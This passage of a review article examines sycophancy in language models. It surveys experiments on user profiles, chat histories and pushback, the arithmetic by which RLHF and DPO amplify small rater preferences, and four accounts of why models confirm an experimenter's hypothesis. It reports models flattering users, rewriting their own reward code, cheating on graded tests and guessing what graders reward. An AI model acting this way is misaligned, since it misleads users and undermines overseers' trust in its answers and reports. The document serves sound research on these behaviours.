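There is less current evidence about stated identity, the cue that Perez and colleagues began with. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, is the closest. It used 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with one of 953 invented people. A grading model counted agreement as inappropriate only when the person's claim called for correction or qualification.

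Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before their message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Someone else's profile made little difference. The rate rose in every model, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 48%.

The wrong profile had little effect, so the description has to fit the message for models to agree more. The model may use the profile to work out what the person would like to hear, or the profile may make the claim more believable. Someone who boasts about their cooking, for example, is more credible if the profile mentions ten years in restaurant kitchens, so some of the extra agreement might be reasonable.

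The person's attitude to disagreement seems to matter more than the profile. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of the messages that showed little willingness to hear another view and 14% of those that showed a lot. The two sets contained different messages, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also replaced the profile with long conversations. Adding an invented person's past chats, roughly the length of a short book, raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points. Chats from a different invented person also raised it, which suggests that personal conversation has some effect whatever it reveals about the user. Equally long exchanges about maths, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points.

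### Real chat histories

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges sent their everyday queries to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave models new prompts, with and without a student's conversation history in context.

One set of prompts asked for personal advice and was based on ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In all ten cases, the forum had decided that the poster had. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the posts so that any of the students could plausibly have sent them, and end each one with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

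Five models replied with no context, with a student's full history, or with a summary of the student based on that history (a "memory profile"). Many commercial chatbots keep similar summaries.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
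| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

The large increases with memory profiles are hard to interpret because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. The full history contained everything in the profile and more, but had a much smaller effect on Gemini, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini. As Jain and colleagues suggest, the instruction may matter more than the information about the user.

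Other results also suggest that the models' agreement did not come from what they had learned about the student. Unrelated chats with no personal details raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini, about as much as the student's own history did. (Llama often produced gibberish after long contexts, so the researchers dropped 38% of the histories and 55% of the unrelated chats for that model.) In the two models where the researchers checked, how well the model had understood the student's personality made no significant difference.

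The second set of prompts is a better test of inferred beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a policy the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration and taxes. The students saw explanations written with and without their history, in random order, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each matched their politics. They also rated how accurately the model guessed their political views from the history. Claude's guess was at least somewhat accurate for 45% of the students and GPT's for 71%.

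On average, the history did not bring the explanations closer to the students' views. But when a model had inferred a student's views very accurately, its explanations matched them a quarter to half a point better than when it could not infer them at all. One would expect this if models fit their answers to the beliefs they infer.

The result is suggestive at best. The same students rated both the guesses and the explanations, and the analysis does not adjust for how generous each student was overall, so students who gave high marks to everything would contribute to the link. Some students may also have stated their politics outright during the two weeks, which would have left the model little to infer.

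### How often it happens in use

Experiments show what changes a model's answers, but not how often users get sycophantic ones. The best source on that is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), based on a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly.

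Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In the relationship conversations, Claude often agreed that a partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness when they asked it to.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. Users pushed back more often about relationships (21% of conversations) than elsewhere (15% on average), which may partly explain the higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. But these figures compare different people with different problems, so they can't show that pushback caused the sycophancy.

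The 9% is not comparable with the 30% to 73% that Jain and colleagues found without any context, because they chose only cases in which the user was in the wrong, and many people who ask Claude for guidance are not in the wrong. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when it had to continue relationship conversations that earlier models had handled badly.

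### When the cue is also evidence

Users are sometimes right, so a user's opinion can be a reason to change an answer. Shapira and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call sycophancy is a model giving too much weight to information, whoever it comes from. To test this, they attributed the same wrong answer to different sources. Models followed the user more often than an unnamed third party, but followed experts and textbooks much more often than the user. Models also accepted a source's answer more often when the prompt gave a higher accuracy rate for that source. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

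Shapira and colleagues also varied who the model was told would read its reply: the user, who might respond, or only a private grader. The user's wrong opinion had about the same effect in both cases. This counts against the idea that models calculate how to please whoever is reading. It doesn't rule out a habit of agreeing, learned from people's approval in training, since such a habit could persist even when the user won't see the reply.

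A low sycophancy score can mean that a model resists changing its answer even when it should. Claude Opus 5 rarely adopted the user's answer, but it also adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less likely to accept good information from other sources. Botas and colleagues avoid part of this problem by removing prompts that contain new evidence, but they acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs would still do well on their test.

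### Questions without a right answer

When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether a user's opinion made the model less accurate. Many of the studies on advice and politics have no such check. *Ask Don't Tell* uses deliberately debatable questions, and its graders judged the manner of each answer without comparing it with what the model had told someone of the opposite opinion. A model that replies warmly to "I believe early risers are healthier" might have given the same answer whatever the user believed. A stronger test, which can be used even for matters of taste, is to see whether the model's verdict changes when the user takes the other side.

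Jain and colleagues used the Reddit forum's verdicts in place of a right answer. But the forum had judged the original posts, and ChatGPT's rewriting removed many of their details. If those details made the poster look bad, a model that found no fault with the poster in the shorter version may have been right.

### Stated and inferred beliefs

Most of these experiments state the user's opinion in the prompt. This is true of the academic test, the bet and all the assertions in the UK study. In the Meta study, the person also makes the claim in the message, and the profile only adds background. The main evidence on beliefs that users imply but don't state is the Pander Score, which covers many models and topics but only beliefs that show in the wording. There is little evidence on beliefs that a model must guess from someone's history beyond the political test, which used 38 students and two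 models.

Researchers have more evidence about inferred wishes. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to describe what the writer of a message might want. For messages about personal problems and conflicts, the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation". *Social Priors* (2026) used the same method on 300 requests for advice and found that a model's replies were more validating when it had described the user as wanting emotional support. The correlation was 0.31, so the descriptions account for about a tenth of the variation in how validating the replies were. Cheng and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.62.

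Models may also guess wrongly what users want. When Cheng and colleagues asked people what they would want from a reply, participants expected objective information more often from an AI than from another person asked the same question.

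## How preference optimization rewards answers that fit the listener

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Even a slight preference of this kind can produce a model that agrees almost every time, or one that fits its answers to beliefs the user never stated.

### From raters' choices to a trained model

In the classic version of preference optimization, developers fit a reward model to raters' choices between pairs of answers. The fitting usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

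P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, or rewards. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as r(A) − r(B) grows. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

The developers then train the chat model to write answers that score well. If the score were the only goal, the model could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers also penalise it for moving away from where it started. Training tries to maximise

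average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The developers choose β, which sets how heavily the distance counts. (It has nothing to do with the slope β in the Pander Score.) The problem has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

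Z makes the new probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1. Training only approximates this optimum. Methods that skip the reward model are also designed to reach it. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), treats β × ln(new probability / starting probability) as an answer's reward and adjusts the chat model until those rewards fit the raters' choices.

### How a slight preference grows

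Suppose that agreeing with the user adds 0.3 to an answer's reward. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters then prefer the agreeing answer about 57% of the time. But if β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.3 / 0.1), or about 20, so a model that started out equally likely to agree or disagree will agree about 95% of the time. With β at 1, it would agree 57% of the time, as often as raters preferred agreement. A small β exaggerates the raters' preference because it lets the model move far from its starting point.

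Now suppose the user gives a cue instead of stating a belief, and 80% of the people who write such prompts hold the belief. An answer that endorses it gains 0.3 with those users and loses 0.3 with the other 20%, so the expected gap is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.18. The trained model endorses the belief about 86% of the time.

| How likely the cue makes the belief | Expected reward gap | How often the trained model endorses it |
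|---|---|---|
| 100% (the user states it) | 0.30 | 95% |
| 80% | 0.18 | 86% |
| 60% | 0.06 | 65% |
| 50% (no cue) | 0 | 50% |

The reward gap is proportional to how far the cue moves the probability from 50%, so a model trained this way responds to an inferred belief in proportion to its confidence in that inference. Nobody has to design this, because the reward model learns the gap from the raters' comparisons alone. If 80% of the raters who see such a prompt favour the belief and 20% favour its opposite, the answer endorsing the belief wins about 54% of comparisons, which gives a reward gap of 0.18.

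The example leaves out the model's starting probability and raters' preference for accuracy, both of which matter in practice. If a model begins with a 1% chance of endorsing a claim, multiplying the odds by 20 raises that chance only to 17%, so training should have less effect on facts the model knows well than on matters of opinion. If accuracy adds 0.5 to an answer's score and agreement adds 0.3, an answer that endorses a false belief scores 0.2 less than one that corrects it, and training reduces endorsement from 50% to 12%.

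Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the classic form of preference optimization.) When the optimization is weak, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. When it is strong, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can increase sycophancy even if correcting answers score higher on average. Preference optimization can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on what raters choose.

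### What raters choose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether human raters in a dataset collected by Anthropic preferred answers that agreed with the user. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features predicted the raters' choices correctly on 71% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

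Other things being equal, no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24, so the 0.3 in the example is slightly high but realistic.

The study can't show how much raters reward agreement with an unstated belief. GPT-4 labelled stated and implied beliefs separately, but the statistical model could not reliably separate their effects, so Sharma and colleagues reported only the combined effect.

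Requests for advice provide some evidence, because people asking for advice seldom state a belief outright. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers raters preferred with the ones they rejected. In 1,445 advice requests from three datasets, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user's feelings or perspective, against 33% of the rejected ones. Preferred answers also avoided direct guidance slightly more often (58% against 54%), but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. The pattern was the same in 10,000 pairs from the Anthropic dataset. These comparisons don't adjust for other qualities of the answers, and a kind word may be part of a good answer, so they only suggest that raters reward answers that fit what the user seems to want.

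Sharma and colleagues also tested whether raters prefer a correction to a persuasive falsehood. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun looks yellow from space. For each, they prepared a correction with an explanation and a sycophantic answer chosen from 4,096 attempts for its high reward. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 showed the same pattern, and scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. The raters were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, and they may have been unable to tell which answer was right. Raters can therefore reward agreement with a user's belief even when the answer is not addressed to them.

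### What optimization then does

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. They then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average than the correcting ones.

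To check whether these gaps predict behaviour, they had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies optimizes harder for reward. As the number of replies grew, the chosen reply became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and less sycophantic on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after full preference optimization than before it.

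Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found more mixed results in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model's feedback on arguments shifted further towards what the user said they liked, and it more often repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But using the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 replies reduced both the repeated mistakes and agreement with users' wrong answers. In a second model, trained with a different reward model, biased feedback and agreement with wrong answers rose, while repeated mistakes showed no clear trend. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and the training did not remove this.

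### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case outside research is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

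The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's checks before the release relied partly on the same kind of approval. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response.

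OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so the role of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is an informed guess by people who could see the training. If they are right, the reward based on those ratings raised agreement, which another reward had been keeping down.

### Agreement before any rater is involved

Some base models are sycophantic, so preference optimization cannot be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early findings. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in large base versions of Google's PaLM, and it increased with model size. But the same year, the pseudonymous researcher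 nostalgebraist repeated one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families, ranging from base models to finished products. They put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how much it raised the probability of B relative to the model's own answer. Every base model moved towards the suggestion, and did so more when it came from a professor than from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Later training kept this order almost entirely and greatly widened the differences in three of the five families. But much of the effect has little to do with deference, since just mentioning that B was one of the options had between half and all of the effect of the professor's endorsement.

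The same models behaved differently when the user objected to an answer they had already given. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept a correct answer, while every later version gave it up more often than its base model. Finished models followed "I think the answer is X" on 12 to 52% of questions when it came before the question, and on 61 to 100% when it was a reply to their own answer. Yao and colleagues conclude that deferring to a claim in the prompt comes from learning to predict text, and backing down in conversation comes from later training.

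Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, disagree about the first part. They used seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggested answer, and counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the one the cue pointed to. In four of five model families, the base model switched less than 4% as often as the finished model. In the fifth, Qwen 2.5, the base model switched more often than the finished one. This may be because its developers had used chat models to filter its training text and write some of it.

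Yao and colleagues attribute such disagreements to measurement, but their explanation doesn't reconcile the two studies, which tested several of the same base models. They argue that a finished model's answers are firmer, so a suggestion can move it just as far without changing its answer. That would explain why finished models change their answers less often, but Gupta and colleagues found that they change them far more often.

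### How much each stage adds

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct evidence against preference optimization as the main cause of sycophancy. It uses three tests to track sycophancy in three small open models through training. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer as the user objects with increasing force. The second measures how often it sides with the opinion of a user who has described their background and beliefs, where 50% would be neutral. The third averages several of the social measures from *ELEPHANT*.

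| Test and model | Base model | After example conversations | After preference optimization | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer: SmolLM3 | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| Abandons correct answer: OLMo 3 | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Abandons correct answer: Tülu 3 | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |
| Shares user's opinion: SmolLM3 | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Shares user's opinion: OLMo 3 | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
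| Shares user's opinion: Tülu 3 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
| Social sycophancy: SmolLM3 | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| Social sycophancy: OLMo 3 | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Social sycophancy: Tülu 3 | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

Preference optimization raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4 points on average. Training on example conversations had much larger effects on social sycophancy. The biggest increase after that stage, 12 points in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came from reinforcement learning on scored tasks.

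These results are evidence against the idea that raters' approval creates sycophancy from nothing. Raters may still have contributed, because many of the example conversations were written by other language models that had themselves been through preference optimization. A model that imitates their answers could pick up a habit they learned from raters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but cannot trace it, because the developers of the larger models don't publish their training data. The three models are also much smaller than the ones most people use.

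### Agreement that no rater rewarded

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied one of the same models, OLMo 3. They asked it 1,000 questions that it could answer correctly and then challenged it in 11 ways. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference optimization and 32% afterwards. Yang and colleagues had found an increase of only 3 points, but their tougher objections already made the model give in about 60% of the time before preference optimization, which left less room for a rise.

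The training data contained almost nothing that looked like sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one exchange, and only 11 involved a user correcting a fact. Preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer about 11% of the time.

The cause seems to be how the developers made the comparisons. For about half of them, the developers labelled an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred and one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected, without anyone judging the answers. They did this because the large model generally writes better, but it is also about 22 times as likely as the tiny one to back down when challenged. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, so it apparently taught OLMo 3 the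 large model's habit of backing down along with its better writing.

Blank and colleagues tested this by swapping the labels, so that the tiny model's answers counted as preferred. The trained model backed down only 0.6% of the time. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' rates of backing down accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy. Training on the large model's answers without the contrast produced less than half the increase.

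This is strong evidence that preference optimization can cause sycophancy, but it contradicts the usual explanation that people reward agreement and the model learns to agree, because the comparisons here did not favour agreement. In Tülu 3, where another model judged answers from many sources, preference optimization made the model slightly less likely to back down. The source of the comparisons may therefore matter more than whether a model goes through preference optimization.

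### Training models to agree less

A simple remedy that follows from the formula is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.3 would cancel the reward for agreeing and return the model to 50%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove that such a penalty, set just large enough to prevent an increase in sycophancy, changes the trained model as little as possible. They did not train a model with it, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. Applying the penalty requires detecting agreement reliably, which is hard when the user only hints at a belief. It also requires knowing which beliefs are false, since otherwise the model would learn to contradict users who are right.

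Developers can also reverse the comparisons. Cheng and colleagues used DPO to train a small Llama model to prefer answers that did not validate the user in cases where people had not done so either. On advice requests, the original model validated users 59 percentage points more often than people did, and the retrained model 12 points less often. The retrained model also became less evasive, although the training had not targeted that. Using the same method to stop the model accepting users' framing of a problem made no real difference.

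In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), developers instruct a model to misbehave while training it on examples of bad behaviour. The model is meant to associate the behaviour with the instruction, and so behave better when the instruction is absent.

### Does sycophancy spread to pleasing other judges?

In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks with flawed scoring. The first rewarded agreement with a user's politics, and later ones rewarded more serious cheating. In rare cases, the models then rewrote the code that calculated their reward, which they had never been trained to do. Training them not to be sycophantic made this rarer but did not eliminate it. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, cites the study as an example of models altering the tests meant to check their code. The result suggests that learning to satisfy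 one flawed scoring method can carry over to others, but the training rewarded several kinds of cheating besides sycophancy, so it can't show what rewarding sycophancy alone would do.

Later work has concentrated on cheating. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards a certain behaviour, and the other described a grader that rewards the opposite. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows how much the model follows what it has learned the grader rewards. The average difference was 33 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. Training the model to exploit particular tests had apparently made it more likely to do what graders reward in general.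 None of these studies ran the corresponding experiment on a model trained only to agree with users.

Existing evidence suggests that the forms of sycophancy are only loosely connected. Reinforcement learning increased some forms in Anthropic's models but not others. Cheng and colleagues' training against one form reduced a second but hardly changed a third. They also note that a small Llama model agreed with factual errors twice as often as a larger one in earlier tests, yet the two were about equally sycophantic when giving advice.

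### From users to experimenters

On the approval account, models learn from preference optimization to agree with users, and this tendency carries over to experimenters. The evidence on raters doesn't establish that it carries over. The raters in these studies judged answers to people with opinions, questions and personal troubles, and none is known to have rewarded an answer for confirming a researcher's hypothesis.

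The formula can't fill this gap, because it gives the best response to a prompt only once the reward for that prompt is known. How a model treats an unfamiliar prompt depends on how broad a habit it learned. The habit would extend to a researcher's hypothesis if training taught the model to give whatever answer the writer of a message seems to hope for, but not if it taught the model to be gentle about people's relationships and poems.

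Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest two reasons why raters favour agreement, but neither applies easily to research questionnaires. Agreement can seem kind or supportive, but a questionnaire sent to a model a thousand times rarely shows anyone's feelings. Raters may also share the user's mistaken belief, but few are likely to have a view on, say, whether the order of two questions affects the answers. However, OLMo 3 learned to back down through training on comparisons that did not reward agreement, so a model could learn to confirm hypotheses even if no rater had approved of its doing so.

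If the habit is broad enough, a model that follows the expected reward should confirm a hypothesis more often the more clearly the prompt reveals it. Orne, by contrast, suspected that cues work best when they are not too obvious.

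## Four explanations for a model that confirms the experimenter's hypothesis

A model could confirm an experimenter's hypothesis without having learned to please anyone. Suppose a researcher tells a model, "I expect waits to feel longer in red rooms than in blue ones", describes a ten-minute wait in a red room, and asks how long it felt. The model answers "fourteen minutes", which fits the hypothesis. There are at least four possible explanations for this answer.

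On the approval account, preference optimization taught the model to give people the answers they hope for, and the researcher seemed to hope for a long estimate. On the script account, descriptions of experiments usually go on to report the expected result, and the model continued this one the same way. On the grader account, reinforcement learning taught the model to work out what a task rewards, and a long estimate looked likely to score well. On the instruction account, the model took the researcher's sentence as a request for a long estimate, or as evidence that red rooms make waits feel longer.

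### The approval account

A chat model that tends to agree with users would also agree with researchers, unless training taught it to make an exception for them. An experimenter is usually just another user, whose questionnaire arrives as a user message like a request for a recipe, often with nothing to show that the sender is a scientist who wants an unbiased answer. Researchers also reveal their hopes much as other people do, by saying what they expect or by asking leading questions.

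*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes how such agreement could distort evidence. An agreeable assistant draws its examples from the world as it would be if the user's hypothesis were true, instead of from the actual world, as an unbiased assistant would. The paper's idea concerns people who ask a chatbot for evidence, but it also applies to a researcher who uses a model as a participant.

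For example, suppose 80% of people overestimate the wait if the red-room hypothesis is true, and 50% do if it is false. A researcher who starts out undecided asks a model to answer as ten different people, and eight of the answers are overestimates. Each overestimate multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by 1.6 (0.8 / 0.5), and each of the other two answers multiplies them by 0.4 (0.2 / 0.5), so the researcher's confidence rises from 50% to 87%. If the hypothesis is false and the model had answered as real people would, about five answers would have been overestimates, and confidence would have fallen to about 10%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but in the first the researcher mistakenly treats the answers as independent evidence when the model based them on the hypothesis.

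This calculation describes the biased data but not the reason for the bias, so it would work equally well if one of the other accounts were true.

### The script account

Many texts in a base model's training data state a hypothesis, describe a study and report the results. The results usually agree with the hypothesis because journals prefer positive findings. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to supply a confirming result even if no one has trained it to be agreeable.

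The pattern a model learned could be specific to one experiment or general. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran classic psychology experiments on models, including Solomon Asch's test of conformity. Asch's participants judged the lengths of lines after several accomplices had all given the same wrong answer, and they went along with the group about a third of the time. A model might remember this result, or it might have learned only that participants in conformity experiments conform, in which case it could act out conformity with materials it had never seen.

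To separate these possibilities, Bose replaced each experiment's familiar content with invented equivalents, such as strings of symbols in place of lines. If an effect disappears with the new content, the model was probably recalling the original. If the effect survives, the model may be following a general script, but the other accounts could also explain it. Bose acknowledges that nobody can be sure what a model's training text contained.

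Following the script is sometimes appropriate. If a researcher asks a model to predict how a typical person would behave in Asch's experiment, the published result is a good answer. But that answer is misleading if the researcher treats it as a new replication, or as proof that the model itself gives in to social pressure.

### The grader account

The fullest argument for the grader account is in a post on an AI safety forum that applies Orne's idea of demand characteristics to language model training. The post opens with a partly fictional story about the Stanford prison experiment, a 1971 study in which students played guards and prisoners. One guard has read the lead researcher's earlier work and suspects that the study is meant to show that prisons make guards cruel. Whenever he is cruel, he hears the researchers getting excited behind a wall, so he becomes crueller. The researchers conclude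 that the prison environment changed him.

The argument about models has five steps:

1. From its training text, a base model learns how developers train and test language models, including what reward models are and what safety tests look like.
2. This knowledge doesn't make the model pursue reward, just as learning that an activity triggers a reward signal in the brain doesn't by itself make a person take it up.
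3. During later training, the model sometimes recognises that a task is probably scored, and reasons about what the scoring rewards.
4. This reasoning raises the score wherever the scoring is flawed. If a rubric rewards answers that sound confident, for example, a model that guesses this will outscore one that only tries to be correct.
5. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to high scores, so the model reasons this way more and more often, although nobody told it to.

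The model therefore doesn't need to want reward, though other writers usually assume that it does. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, for instance, describes the classic reward-seeker as a model that wants a high reward on its current task. The forum post also contrasts its account with scheming, in which a model strategically pursues a hidden goal of its own. A schemer would keep its goal in every setting, whereas a model that had only learned to guess the rubric should guess less when nothing suggests a test.

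The prison story is an imperfect example for this argument because the guard is glad he gave the researchers what they wanted. He is an ordinary good subject, so his story could illustrate the approval account just as well.

The post's main evidence is the written reasoning of an unfinished version of OpenAI's o3, in which the model discussed being tested far more often late in reinforcement learning than early on. On OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya report that reasoning about scoring and oversight increased before o3 had any safety training, and that newer models show a similar trend. This fits the last step of the argument, but it doesn't show that the reasoning began with what the model had read. Researchers would have to test that by training two models, only one of which knew about such tests, and comparing them. The post proposes this experiment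 but doesn't report one.

Højmark and colleagues provide evidence that behaviour changes along with the reasoning. They applied their method of invented documents to four versions of o3 from different points in the same training. In the documents, the grader preferred one coding style, such as single quotation marks, while the user community, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law favoured the opposite. Later versions sided with the grader more often against each of these three, while their preferences among the three changed comparatively little. All four versions had already begun reinforcement learning, so the study can't show how a base model would behave.

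A model that guesses what a grader rewards may guess wrong. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how a model could correctly recognise a safety test but conclude that it rewards following dangerous instructions, when it actually tests whether the model refuses them. If the grader account is right, a model will therefore confirm a hypothesis only when it expects confirmation to be rewarded.

This explanation may also apply only in some settings. Nostalgebraist (2026), in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in tests by the evaluation group METR that the results could not yield a meaningful score, yet it seems not to cheat in nostalgebraist's own daily use. Nostalgebraist suggests that models pursue a grader's approval mainly when a task looks graded. In the comments, a researcher who studies reward-seeking objected that models also cheat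 fairly regularly in everyday coding. If nostalgebraist is right, a numbered questionnaire with a fixed answer format should produce more approval-seeking than a chat with a researcher about a half-formed idea.

Nostalgebraist also distinguishes reflexes formed by past reward from flexible pursuit of reward. A reflex persists even when the model has good evidence that it no longer works, as when a chatbot keeps using a phrase the user has called annoying. A model that pursues reward flexibly changes its behavior when the evidence about what earns reward changes. Applied to the approval account, this means that a model with a reflex to agree may confirm a hypothesis even when the experimenter says a disconfirming answer would be more welcome, whereas a model that works out what the experimenter would like should change its answer.

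### The instruction account

Developers train chat models to do what people ask, and "I want to show that red rooms make waits feel longer" can easily sound like a request to help show it. Some researchers who write this do want an illustration, and a model that provides one has done nothing wrong. The name of an experiment can also work as an instruction. As Bose points out, telling a model it is in a conformity experiment puts the word "conformity" into its instructions.

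If models respond to hypothesis cues in this way, direct requests should affect them more than stated expectations do. In economic games run by Jonathan de Quidt and his co-authors, asking people for a favour changed their behaviour much more than telling them what the researchers expected.

Other cues are better understood as evidence. If a prompt says "research suggests that red rooms make waits feel longer", a sensible reader who knows little about the subject should find the claim more likely. Shapira and colleagues explain much of models' agreement with users on factual questions this way, and support the explanation with an experiment on two small open models. They found the 1,000 weights (a model's adjustable numbers) whose removal should most reduce agreement with users' mistaken claims, and set them to zero. The models then agreed with users less, but were also less likely to accept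 correct information from experts, reference works and tools. Their general abilities hardly changed.

However, sycophancy and deference to reliable sources are not identical. When Shapira and colleagues searched for the weights behind deference, about a third of the 1,000 they found were also among those for sycophancy, whereas repeated searches for the sycophancy weights had 70 to 85% in common. They also found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces overly positive feedback or excessive validation of the user. Treating opinions as evidence may explain why a model accepts a researcher's claim about red rooms, but it less naturally explains why a model praises the researcher's experiment.

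### What each account predicts

The four explanations differ on when in training the tendency to confirm a hypothesis should appear and which prompt changes should strengthen or remove it.

| Test | Approval account | Script account | Grader account | Instruction account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model compared with later versions | Weak in the base model; grows with preference optimization if the comparisons teach agreement | Already present in the base model | Grows with reinforcement learning on scored tasks | Requests have more effect after training on example conversations; evidence already has some effect in the base model |
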